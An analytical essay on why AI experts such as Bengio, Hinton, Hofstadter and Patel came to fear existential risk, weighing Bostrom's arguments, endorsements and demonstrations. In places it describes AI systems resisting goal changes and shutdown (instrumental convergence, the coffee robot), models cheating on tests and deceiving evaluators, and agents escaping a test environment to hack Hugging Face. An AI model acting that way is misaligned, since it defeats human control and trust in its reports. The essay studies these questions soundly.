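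Brundage (2015), in the review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, clearly explains Bostrom's main argument. Bostrom thinks AI has a fair chance of reaching human level by the middle of the century. It might then go far beyond that level quickly, because people can copy and edit a digital mind or give it more memory, and a system that is good at AI research could improve itself. Progress might even be so quick that one project would outstrip everyone else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not make the system kind. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to protect itself, gather resources and stop people from changing that goal, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. A system that followed a careless instruction literally could therefore be disastrous and very hard to stop. Bostrom's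 colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom worries that solving this control problem will take longer than building the AI.

Qualified people did object. Brundage reports three of their objections:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills. There is no one place to improve it, so no single project could race ahead of the rest of the world.
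- Katja Grace, who later led the large survey of AI researchers, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. This weakens the case for a sudden leap once AI systems do AI research.
- Yoshua Bengio suggested that problems may become exponentially harder as a mind improves, so that machines would run into the same wall as people.

All three dispute how fast or how far AI would surpass us, but none shows that a vastly superior machine with the wrong goals would be safe. Other critics disputed the date. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away", and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like it within five to ten years. Etzioni had written about the deeper questions decades earlier but dropped them because he thought they were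 too remote to think about productively. After the progress of the following decade, that reason no longer holds.

Karnofsky's claim that the critics had no good answer is therefore truer of some parts of the book than of others. Hanson's objection was serious, and if he is right, a single runaway machine is much less likely. But few critics tried to show that people could control a superintelligence once it existed, which was the part of the argument that bore most directly on conditional risk.

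Bengio later reasoned as Karnofsky had. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in 2023 that for weeks he had been asking people to convince him not to worry, and that nobody had. He put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20%. Many people, including his fellow pioneer Yann LeCun, were offering him counterarguments by then, so he must have meant that none was good enough. Unlike Karnofsky, he could judge the technical arguments as a specialist.

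### Who endorsed the book

The best-known endorsements came from Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Stuart Russell and Sam Altman, of whom only Russell was an AI researcher. Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI.

Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". But in June, before it came out, he had already told the television channel CNBC that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. Russell had been concerned for longer. His textbook discussed the possibility that success in AI could mean the end of the human race, and in the spring of 2014 he published a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists warning against complacency about superintelligent machines. (Khatchadourian lists Hawking among the people who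 echoed Bostrom's warning, though that article appeared about two months before the book.)

Gates and Altman are more likely to have learned something from Bostrom's book, since their best-known warnings date from early 2015, after it was published. Gates recommended the book and asked how people could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is". Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had read on the subject. We can't tell from their praise what either man had thought a year earlier.

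Russell's earlier concern makes him a poor example of someone the book persuaded. It also makes his endorsement better evidence for outsiders that the danger is real, because he did not simply take Bostrom's word for it.

### Oxford's evidence for the book's influence

In 2021 British universities submitted case studies to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that affects how much public money they receive. They had to show that their research had changed something outside academia. The University of Oxford's case study *AI* argues that the work of Bostrom's institute did this, and gives *Superintelligence* a central place in the argument.

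Oxford reports that the book has sold more than 250,000 copies, appeared in 31 translations and reached over seven million people. The last figure appears to be the sum of 4.8 million views of Bostrom's TED talk on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube, which counts some people more than once. Copies sold are a better measure of readership, but buyers may leave a difficult book unfinished, and those who finish it may disagree with it.

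Oxford says that dozens of people publicly claimed the book had changed their perception of AI risk, and offers this as evidence that it changed minds. Someone collected these claims by searching for posts that made them, which leaves out readers who were unmoved or became less worried. There would have been 12,500 converts to quote if the book had persuaded one buyer in twenty, and still 250 if it had persuaded only one in a thousand. Dozens of claims would be about equally easy to collect in either case, so the collection's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

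Even the quotations don't all show that the book persuaded its readers. One reader says that Bostrom "has convinced me", but another wants to change fields because the control problem would be the most important one humanity ever faces "if this book is correct". The second reader accepts that the question matters but doesn't say whether Bostrom is right. Both are unnamed members of the public, so we can't learn much about experts from either.

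The evidence from Open Philanthropy is stronger, since it comes from a named organisation that had committed nearly $115 million to work on AI risk. Oxford says that Open Philanthropy's chief executive named *Superintelligence* as one of the reasons he became convinced, and cites Karnofsky's 2016 post. But in that post Karnofsky credits seeing how the book "was received", among other things, and in the longer document he says that its message was already familiar to him. Oxford's wording obscures the difference between being persuaded by the book and being persuaded by its reception. In a separate statement, a programme officer does credit Bostrom's ideas directly, including his earlier argument that the distant future matters because of "astronomical waste", the value lost if humanity never settles the universe.

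### Why endorsements may count only once

The main objection to the reception view is that endorsers influence one another. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a book's argument is sound, and then hears three experts endorse it. Each expert would endorse a sound argument with probability 0.6 and an unsound one with probability 0.2, so a single endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. How much the three endorsements together should raise the reader's estimate depends on how far the second and third experts were influenced by the earlier endorsements.

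| How the second and third experts decide | Combined likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each checks the argument independently | 27 | 75% |
| Each has a 50% chance of simply following the first | 5.3 | 37% |
| Both always follow the first | 3 | 25% |

The same thing happens if all three trust the author of one book without checking the reasoning. Their endorsements together are then worth 3, however eminent they are. But reading the same book doesn't by itself make their judgments dependent. Three mathematicians who separately check a proof provide more assurance than one does, unless all three would miss the same errors.

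Prominent readers of *Superintelligence* probably formed their views only partly independently. Russell had thought about the problem for himself, but the circle of people who had worked on it was small. Bostrom had joined an online discussion group in the 1990s that Yudkowsky also belonged to, and the book borrows Yudkowsky's idea that a village idiot and Einstein are close in intelligence compared with a superintelligence. Karnofsky heard the argument first from MIRI and then from Bostrom, but this was largely one line of thought. Brundage joined Bostrom's institute in 2016, the year after he reviewed the book. This doesn't discredit the review, which is critical in places, but an outsider who counted Brundage's and the institute's opinions as separate would be overcounting.

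People can also agree because they are all responding to the same event. In 2009 a panel of AI researchers met at Asilomar in California to consider the long-term dangers, and most were sceptical. Bart Selman, who co-organised it, told Khatchadourian that the general attitude was that the idea was interesting but "it's not going to happen". Six years later, in Puerto Rico, prominent researchers signed a letter calling for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". In between, deep learning had produced advances that surprised much of the field. If those advances caused the warmer reception, the endorsements partly reflected the advances, and a reader should not count the two as fully separate evidence.

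Endorsements can multiply without anyone's beliefs changing. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics had avoided the subject because they did not want to be associated with cranks. After Musk and Gates had spoken about it, a researcher who had worried privately for years could say so with less risk to her reputation. An observer would mistake researchers like her for new converts.

### Hinton's two estimates

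Experts also defer to one another. In 2015, Khatchadourian overheard Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of deep learning, talking with Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting. Hinton did not expect AI before 2070, but he already doubted that people could control it, and said that less intelligent things have no good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. He became publicly alarmed only in 2023, mainly because he had come to think that digital minds were better than biological ones at learning and sharing what they learn.

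In June 2024 Hinton told METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, that he put the existential threat at more than 50%. He said he did not usually give that figure "because there are other people who think it's less". He arrived at 10 to 20% when he took into account the opinions of everyone he knew.

A simple calculation shows that an adjustment of this size is reasonable. Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and a typical colleague's is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. (The median in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5%, for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.) A common way to combine two estimates is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 1 to 4.4, or 19%. There is no sign that Hinton did this calculation. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he called the 10 to 20% "just gut" and gave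 a different reason, that people are ingenious and still in charge of building the machines. He also placed himself between LeCun, who expects people to stay in control, and Yudkowsky, who is confident that they won't, and an estimate chosen to lie between two extremes depends on who happens to hold them.

Such an adjustment may be wise for Hinton but still mislead people who rely on him. An outsider may take the 19% as Hinton's independent judgement and average it again with his colleagues' 5%, which gives about 10%. This counts the colleagues twice and gives Hinton's own thinking only a quarter of the weight. If every expert published only an adjusted figure, the range of published estimates would shrink and nobody could recover what each expert had thought alone.

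The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes only Hinton's "more than 50 percent", which it labels as a personal estimate. That figure is better than his adjusted one for combining independent opinions, but readers who take it as his all-things-considered view will get a number three or four times too high.

People were still criticizing the lower figure in the autumn of 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist said it. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview with *The Guardian*, Hinton answered that he was not making a prediction. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Huang had a point about the number, and Hinton largely conceded it. The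 10 to 20% therefore deserves less weight than an expert measurement would.

### Whether the pioneers have authority on this question

The online essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* begins with a friend of the writer who resisted the arguments about AI risk until Hinton spoke out in May 2023. It discusses whether the friend was right to change his mind so much because of one man.

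The writer sees a case for deferring to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun because each had worked on neural networks for decades, and they were right about what would work when most of the field favoured systems built on logical rules. But the writer also notes that younger researchers were building the most advanced models by 2023, and that the three had not foreseen how fast AI would progress in the preceding few years. They may also have been right for the wrong reason. They chose neural networks because brains have them, whereas the writer thinks the networks succeed because they learn rich mathematical representations. A commenter replied that brains might be capable for the same reason, in which case copying them made sense.

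The essay concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any single expert deserves less weight here than in a settled field. Physicists could calculate roughly what an atomic bomb would do, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence, so the friend had changed their view too much.

That agrees with Karnofsky's conclusion that no field has the relevant expertise. It was still reasonable for him to give weight to AI researchers' failure to refute Bostrom, because he had been assuming that they knew of a technical reason not to worry. They were the right people to ask about that, even if they had no special insight into what a superintelligence would do. Russell's agreement and the lack of a technical rebuttal could properly remove a reason for dismissing the risk, but they were much weaker grounds for saying how large it is.

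Deference helps even less in judging the size of the risk, because the pioneers disagree widely. LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory, and the two shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio for their work on neural networks. All three have read the same papers and know one another's arguments. Yet LeCun has put the danger below 0.01%, and Hinton's own figure is more than five thousand times higher. Someone who defers to the founders of deep learning would still have to choose which one to believe, and couldn't do so by their expertise in the field, since they all have it.

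## The view that the technology itself persuades

The demonstration view is that experts become alarmed because of what they see a technology do. The best evidence for it comes from people who had known the arguments about dangerous AI for years before becoming alarmed. Those arguments hadn't changed when these people became alarmed, so the arguments alone can't explain the timing.

Some researchers said they were waiting for a demonstration. Oren Etzioni, who in 2015 thought AI was remote but would not rule out being wrong, told Khatchadourian, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." That attitude is sensible when the dispute is about dates. A researcher who expects human-level AI in a century usually thinks that particular abilities will be very hard to build. When a machine acquires one of them, she learns that one of her reasons was wrong, and she can test this herself instead of trusting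 an author.

### Yoshua Bengio and *Human Compatible*

Bengio gives the fullest account of such a change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He began his research in 1986 and for most of his career did not think about misuse, because his results fell so far short of human abilities. He later became interested in AI's effects on society, worked in Montreal on a declaration on responsible AI, and favoured rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

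In 2019 Bengio read and evaluated a preprint of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman machines whose behaviour doesn't match human intentions. Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually. He still thought AI research was, on balance, going well, and he carried on with his own. He was glad somebody was studying safety.

He had three reasons for not worrying. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, society would benefit greatly long before it arrived, and systems that distant would probably work so differently from current ones that nobody could design safeguards for them yet. All three reasons depend on the timeline, so a short enough timeline would remove them all.

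A public record from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, supports Bengio's memory of having known the argument. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves an online exchange that began when Yann LeCun posted an article telling people not to fear the Terminator. Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to protect itself. According to the copy on Parlons Futur, Bengio then asked LeCun for his response to Russell's point.

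When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. The ones he found suggested that it was still far from deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. Within a month or two he was more impressed than dismissive. The system had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little beyond computing power, training time and data. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he hoped would supply what was still missing. If scale had achieved this much and he might already have an idea for the rest, he could no longer assume that the rest would take decades. He shortened his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

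In the spring of 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 3 May, according to Fortune, he said his "main concern" was that people would exploit chatbots to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation. By his own account, he read more about AI safety only after his timeline had changed, and then concluded from his reading that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

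Bengio's new timeline could have produced most of his alarm by itself. If he had put the conditional risk at 20% all along, raising the chance of human-level AI within 20 years from 10% to 90% would have taken his overall estimate from 2% to 18% without a single new thought about danger. (The starting figures are invented, though the result happens to be close to the 20% he gave in public in 2023.)

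But his account suggests that the conditional risk rose too. He had noticed that people could turn an innocuous model into a malicious one cheaply and with little data, and his reading convinced him that the control problem was unsolved. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made him reopen a question he had set aside, and he then answered it partly with other people's arguments.

### Geoffrey Hinton and minds that can share what they learn

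Hinton spent decades working on neural networks, thinking that they might succeed a century later. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes how he grew uneasy as he used ChatGPT. Fox News had asked him for an interview, and he amused himself by drafting the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron." When he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke, he was astonished by its answer. It said that he was calling Fox fake news, and that the space before "moron" suggested Fox was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton thinks that a system can't predict words really well without understanding what people are saying, so he rejects the objection that such systems only predict the next word.

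Geoffrey Hinton's alarm came from comparing language models with brains, which he had long thought were more powerful than any computer model. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Sara Brown reports his observation that language models have far fewer connections than a brain yet contain perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person has. This suggested to him that their way of learning might be better than the brain's.

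Hinton set out his explanation in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, which the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) summarised in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). What a brain learns depends on that brain's peculiarities, so a teacher can't copy it into a student, who has to learn by imitation, and it is lost when the teacher dies. Digital hardware uses much more energy, but it can run exact copies of one model on many machines. Each copy trains on different data, and the copies then average the changes to their connection strengths, so every copy gains what the others learned.

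Digital links can carry information far faster than speech, whose capacity Bengio puts at 39 bits a second. At that rate, reciting a model's 100 billion connection strengths, each stored in 16 bits, would take about 1,300 years, while a link that carries 100 billion bits a second would transfer them in 16 seconds.

If Hinton is right, AI won't stop at the human level, which would raise the conditional risk and shorten the timeline to superhuman machines. Bengio accepts this reasoning and credits Hinton's lecture with explaining it well. But he had signed the open letter about two months earlier, so the lecture can't have been what first alarmed him.

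The argument fits neither the demonstration view nor the argument view completely. Hinton had known for decades that computers can copy what they store. He lacked evidence that digital networks could learn well enough for the copying to matter, and language models provided that evidence. He then worked out the implications himself, without needing a book.

### Douglas Hofstadter's collapsing beliefs

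The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), about how a self can arise from lifeless matter. He learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he came to see computers as hopelessly rigid. He thought they could rival human minds in principle, but only after hundreds of years.

In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, Kim asked what had changed. Hofstadter said his doubts began about twenty years earlier. Then, faster and faster, machines did things he had thought they couldn't do. They beat the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages, and answered difficult questions in ordinary prose. He called it "a very traumatic experience" when your core beliefs start to collapse. Asked how soon machines would eclipse people, he said part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

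Hofstadter interpreted these machines with a theory he had held for decades. In the 1960s he wrote a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and wondered why they had no meaning when his own sentences did. He decided that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. ChatGPT met that test most of the time, although he had recently seen it "prove" that 3n + 1 is odd for every whole number n (it is 4 when n is 1). He therefore felt obliged to accept that its words had meaning, and so that it had some ideas, some thought and perhaps some consciousness.

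He thinks AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but he talks more about his fear that people will become insignificant beside minds they understand as little as cockroaches understand humans. He also mentions an interview in which Hinton expressed regret about his life's work, so he was responding to a colleague's alarm as well as to the technology.

### Dwarkesh Patel and the results in mathematics

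Dwarkesh Patel is a commentator, not a scientist, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he had changed his mind over the previous three months about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

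AI's progress in mathematics was an important reason. In 2023, by his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar award. Even people who were already alarmed had not expected quite this pace. In June 2026 Hinton had predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, according to Fortune (2026).

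Patel argued that AI's success in mathematics could carry over to AI research. AI had advanced fastest on mathematical problems where a computer can check the answer, and the philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that it showed little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either, and that AI research depends on such abilities even less than mathematics does. He reasoned that AI companies mostly want better scores rather than the understanding mathematicians seek, and that they can get those scores by persistently combining known ideas.

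Some readers were not convinced. One objected that finding a score that systems can't game is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The Millennium Prize result doesn't settle whether those measures are good enough.

His essay is therefore weaker evidence for the demonstration view than it first appears. He spent those three months debating the question with people on and off his podcast, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, worked with him on significant parts of the research and writing. Larsen's help doesn't show that the scenario persuaded him, since he may have sought it after changing his mind. But he met the new results and the arguments about what they meant in the same few months, and he can't easily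 tell which moved him more.

### How far to trust the accounts

People are often wrong about why they made a judgement. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own judgements by choosing a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. In 2023 ChatGPT was the obvious explanation for a change in an expert's view of AI risk, so experts may have cited it whether or not it had changed their minds.

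People also misremember what they used to think. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reports that when students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Some accounts may still be useful despite these findings. People choose stockings in moments, whereas Bengio thought about his timeline for months and wrote about it soon afterwards. Hindsight bias should also lead converts to understate how far their views have moved, because they remember their old forecasts as closer to what happened than they were. But people telling a conversion story may exaggerate the change. Dated records can show whether they understated or exaggerated it.

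In March 2023 Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, Futurism reports. But in 2015 he had told Bostrom "no sooner than 2070", which was 55 years away. The earliest date he gave in 2015 was close to the latest date he remembered expecting in 2023. He may have shortened his timeline in between, but hindsight would also lead him to remember his earlier estimate as shorter than it was.

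Hinton seems to remember his view of the danger changing more than it did. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says he always thought superintelligence was far off and there was time to worry about it later, and he wishes he had been concerned sooner. But at the 2015 meeting he said he was "in the camp that is hopeless" and compared controlling an AI to a child controlling its parents. He was pessimistic partly because he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research at all, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

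The 2015 conversation supports the demonstration view better than his later memories do. He already thought that people would struggle to control a superior machine, but he kept building towards one for eight years. His timeline changed later. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that it had fallen to between 5 and 20 years by May 2023.

It is unclear which demonstration changed Hinton's view. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, reports that Hinton was shaken when PaLM, a Google model, explained a joke. Rothman describes ChatGPT explaining a different joke, and Noema describes an "epiphany" when OpenAI released GPT-4. These accounts are compatible, since he could have been surprised several times within a year, but no single one should be given much weight. Noema also says the epiphany led him to leave Google, but Hinton told the University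 of Edinburgh (2024) that he left because he was old, and used the opportunity to warn people. He stressed the existential threat because so many others were calling it science fiction.

Hofstadter's fear also predates the 2023 interview. In 2014 he told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified, and he later publicly criticised early GPT models. ChatGPT seems to have deepened that fear.

Patel's old posts match his memory fairly well. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. His example was a video editor who gets to know a client's taste over six months. In December he expected AGI "in the next decade or two", slightly later than the forecast he recalled in 2026.

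In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) considered the idea that companies would automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve everything else. He called it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build one that had it. Eleven months later he was predicting something very close to what he had dismissed. He still thought the models learned poorly on the job, and remarked that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. However, he no longer believed that this weakness would prevent AI from transforming AI research.

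In June 2025 he had already called misaligned superintelligence by 2028 "a totally plausible outcome" and said it made sense to prepare for it. The change in 2026 was to his timeline.

### Why the same machine alarms only some experts

A defender of the argument view can accept all of this and still claim that texts matter, because a book someone has already read may determine how they interpret a later surprise. Suppose two researchers each raise their estimate of the chance that human-level AI arrives within 20 years from 10% to 90% after using GPT-4. One accepted Russell's argument years ago, and the other has never thought about how to control AI.

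| | Conditional risk | Overall risk before GPT-4 | Overall risk after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the argument | 20% | 2% | 18% |
| Never considered it | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Both estimates rise ninefold, but only the first researcher is likely to sign an open letter. In a survey before GPT-4, both would have looked unworried, and the book would have seemed to have no effect. *Engines of Creation* had a similarly delayed effect on Bill Joy.

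Experts who saw the same systems reached different conclusions. Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and by 2023 ran an AI company. He told the Associated Press that the fears were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quoted LeCun as saying that until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design" for intelligent autonomous systems, people were "arguing about the sex of angels". Such systems no longer look so hypothetical, yet LeCun did not join Hinton and Bengio. Hinton's explanation is that LeCun expects people to be able to make machines do what they want because people build them. That is a disagreement about conditional risk, meaning how dangerous such systems would be if they were built, and improvements in AI's mathematical or conversational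 ability will not resolve it.

LeCun's case also shows that hearing an argument isn't enough to persuade an expert. He debated Russell's coffee robot argument in public and rejected its conclusion, while Bengio took the same argument seriously enough to ask for an answer. If the argument view is right, that difference in 2019 helps explain why they reacted so differently in 2023. But their reactions to the argument may reflect older differences in temperament or in how each thinks intelligence works. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record what experts think of the argument before the next surprising system appears, and then see whose views change.

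Some experts don't accept that a demonstration has shown anything. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that did this. Poggio told Khatchadourian that the system merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked, "How do you decide?" His failed forecast was strong evidence that the task was easier than he had thought, but he could still doubt that it required intelligence.

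### An expert who became more hopeful

If experts respond to what they see, well-behaved systems should reassure them. One example is Jan Leike, who works on the alignment problem and writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it "increasingly looks solvable". Companies had begun to train their models much more heavily by trial and error, and it had not been obvious that this would go well. Some researchers feared that it would produce systems that pursued their own goals and deceived people to protect them.

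Leike lists three bad early signs, which were one model that cheated on programming tests, another that often deceived evaluators and a third that lied a lot. He nevertheless became more confident that developers could align such systems after seeing how later training turned out. He lowered his estimate of the conditional risk rather than changing his timeline. The change was modest because he had been fairly optimistic since 2022, and he doesn't think the danger has passed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his warning that the problem being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved.

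Another researcher at Anthropic, where Leike works, saw much the same evidence and drew a gloomier conclusion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, this researcher calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and would find it hard to choose between the considered values of one Claude model and those of an average person, but still reaches the conclusion in the title. The researcher thanks Leike, among other colleagues, for comments, so the two had at least exchanged views. Both can observe how today's models behave, but they have to rely on argument to judge how much that reveals about machines far more capable than people, because neither can observe that yet.

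## The view that stories and interests drive expert alarm

Many of the people who warn that AI could kill everyone work for companies that sell it, or used to. On the story-and-interest view, experts become alarmed because they live among people who tell one another frightening stories about AI, and because those stories bring their companies money and importance. Experts can sincerely believe these stories even though they benefit from believing them.

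### The alarm of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a poll from the same week in which 64% of respondents thought advanced AI at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. (Critics have accused the pollster of asking leading questions about AI.)

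The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, found the reaction odd because Bostrom and others had been saying the same thing for years. Coxon had no new evidence either. When CNN asked him how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to an already public incident from that July, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

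Ball's explanation is that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. It has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and its audience has grown up on stories about intelligent machines. Few journalists or politicians know how to question a technologist's claims, so they assume insiders who call the machines dangerous must be right. The myth also flatters the insiders by implying that only a genius could build something so dangerous, and Ball thinks they have come to believe it. They combine it with a second story, that technical progress is as inevitable as a law of nature, which makes it hard to propose not building the machines.

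In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but complains that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air". He adds that alarm can help sell AI, because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. He also repeats a warning from Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, that talk of extinction may obscure harms AI already causes, such as fraud and faked videos. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, likewise thinks apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital".

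Ball does better at explaining why the public listened to Coxon than why Coxon was afraid. His history also fits his thesis badly. The industry may have spread the story but didn't invent it, since Bostrom, at a university, and Yudkowsky, at a non-profit institute, were both warning about superintelligence before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

### Why Yann LeCun thinks his colleagues are wrong

LeCun understands the technology, and he gives both technical reasons for rejecting the danger and a theory of why his colleagues believe in it.

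One of his technical arguments is that people imagine machines will want power because people do. Digital Trends quotes him as calling the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He argues that evolution gave humans a drive to dominate, and that engineers don't have to build one into machines. Russell's example of the coffee robot was meant to answer this argument, since the robot resists being switched off without having any such drive.

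LeCun also thinks that language models are a dead end. According to the summary of a podcast interview by Effron (2026), *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he says they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. He considers them intrinsically unsafe, but too limited to reach human-level intelligence. In May 2026 he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). That was a poor guide to the rest of the year, in which an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem. Success in mathematics doesn't settle his separate point about acting in the physical world.

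Yann LeCun had "zero concerns" about the Hugging Face incident. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did what people had asked of them and that their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Ball repeats a similar diagnosis by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that, "had they been paying attention", the operators could have switched it off at any time.

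This may be a good reason to blame the company rather than the machine, but careless engineering is one of the ways a dangerous technology causes disasters. If a leading laboratory can't contain today's agents, an observer should raise her estimate of the conditional risk.

LeCun's view of his colleagues has become harsher. In 2023 his fellow AI pioneer Andrew Ng accused big technology companies of "lying" about some of the risks in order to bring in strict rules and shut out competitors. LeCun avoided that word, and VentureBeat quotes him as saying that some leaders were "genuinely worried" but had a "superiority complex" that made them think they could build AI safely and the general public couldn't. By October 2026 he was telling Forlini that effective altruism had made people in the laboratories paranoid, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was "completely deluded".

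In November he went further and accused Amodei of exaggerating the danger for seven years in order to outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the history behind the accusation. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers at Cornell later scored the credibility of the full model's output at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a model half the size that OpenAI had already released.

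So withholding the largest version achieved little by then. But that doesn't show that Amodei was insincere in 2019, when nobody had run the test. It also doesn't answer the argument he made at a 2023 Senate hearing, in the video LeCun was attacking. Whatever his motives were, he was right that a company can monitor a model it hosts and cut off a user, but loses all control of a model it has released.

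LeCun's two accusations also fit together awkwardly. If Amodei is deluded, he believes in the danger, and his warnings need no further motive.

### Criticism that advertises the product

Sceptics disagree about whether frightening people is good for business. LeCun told Axios that chief executives have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", yet he told Forlini that talk of extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gives a reason to think that such talk does sell.

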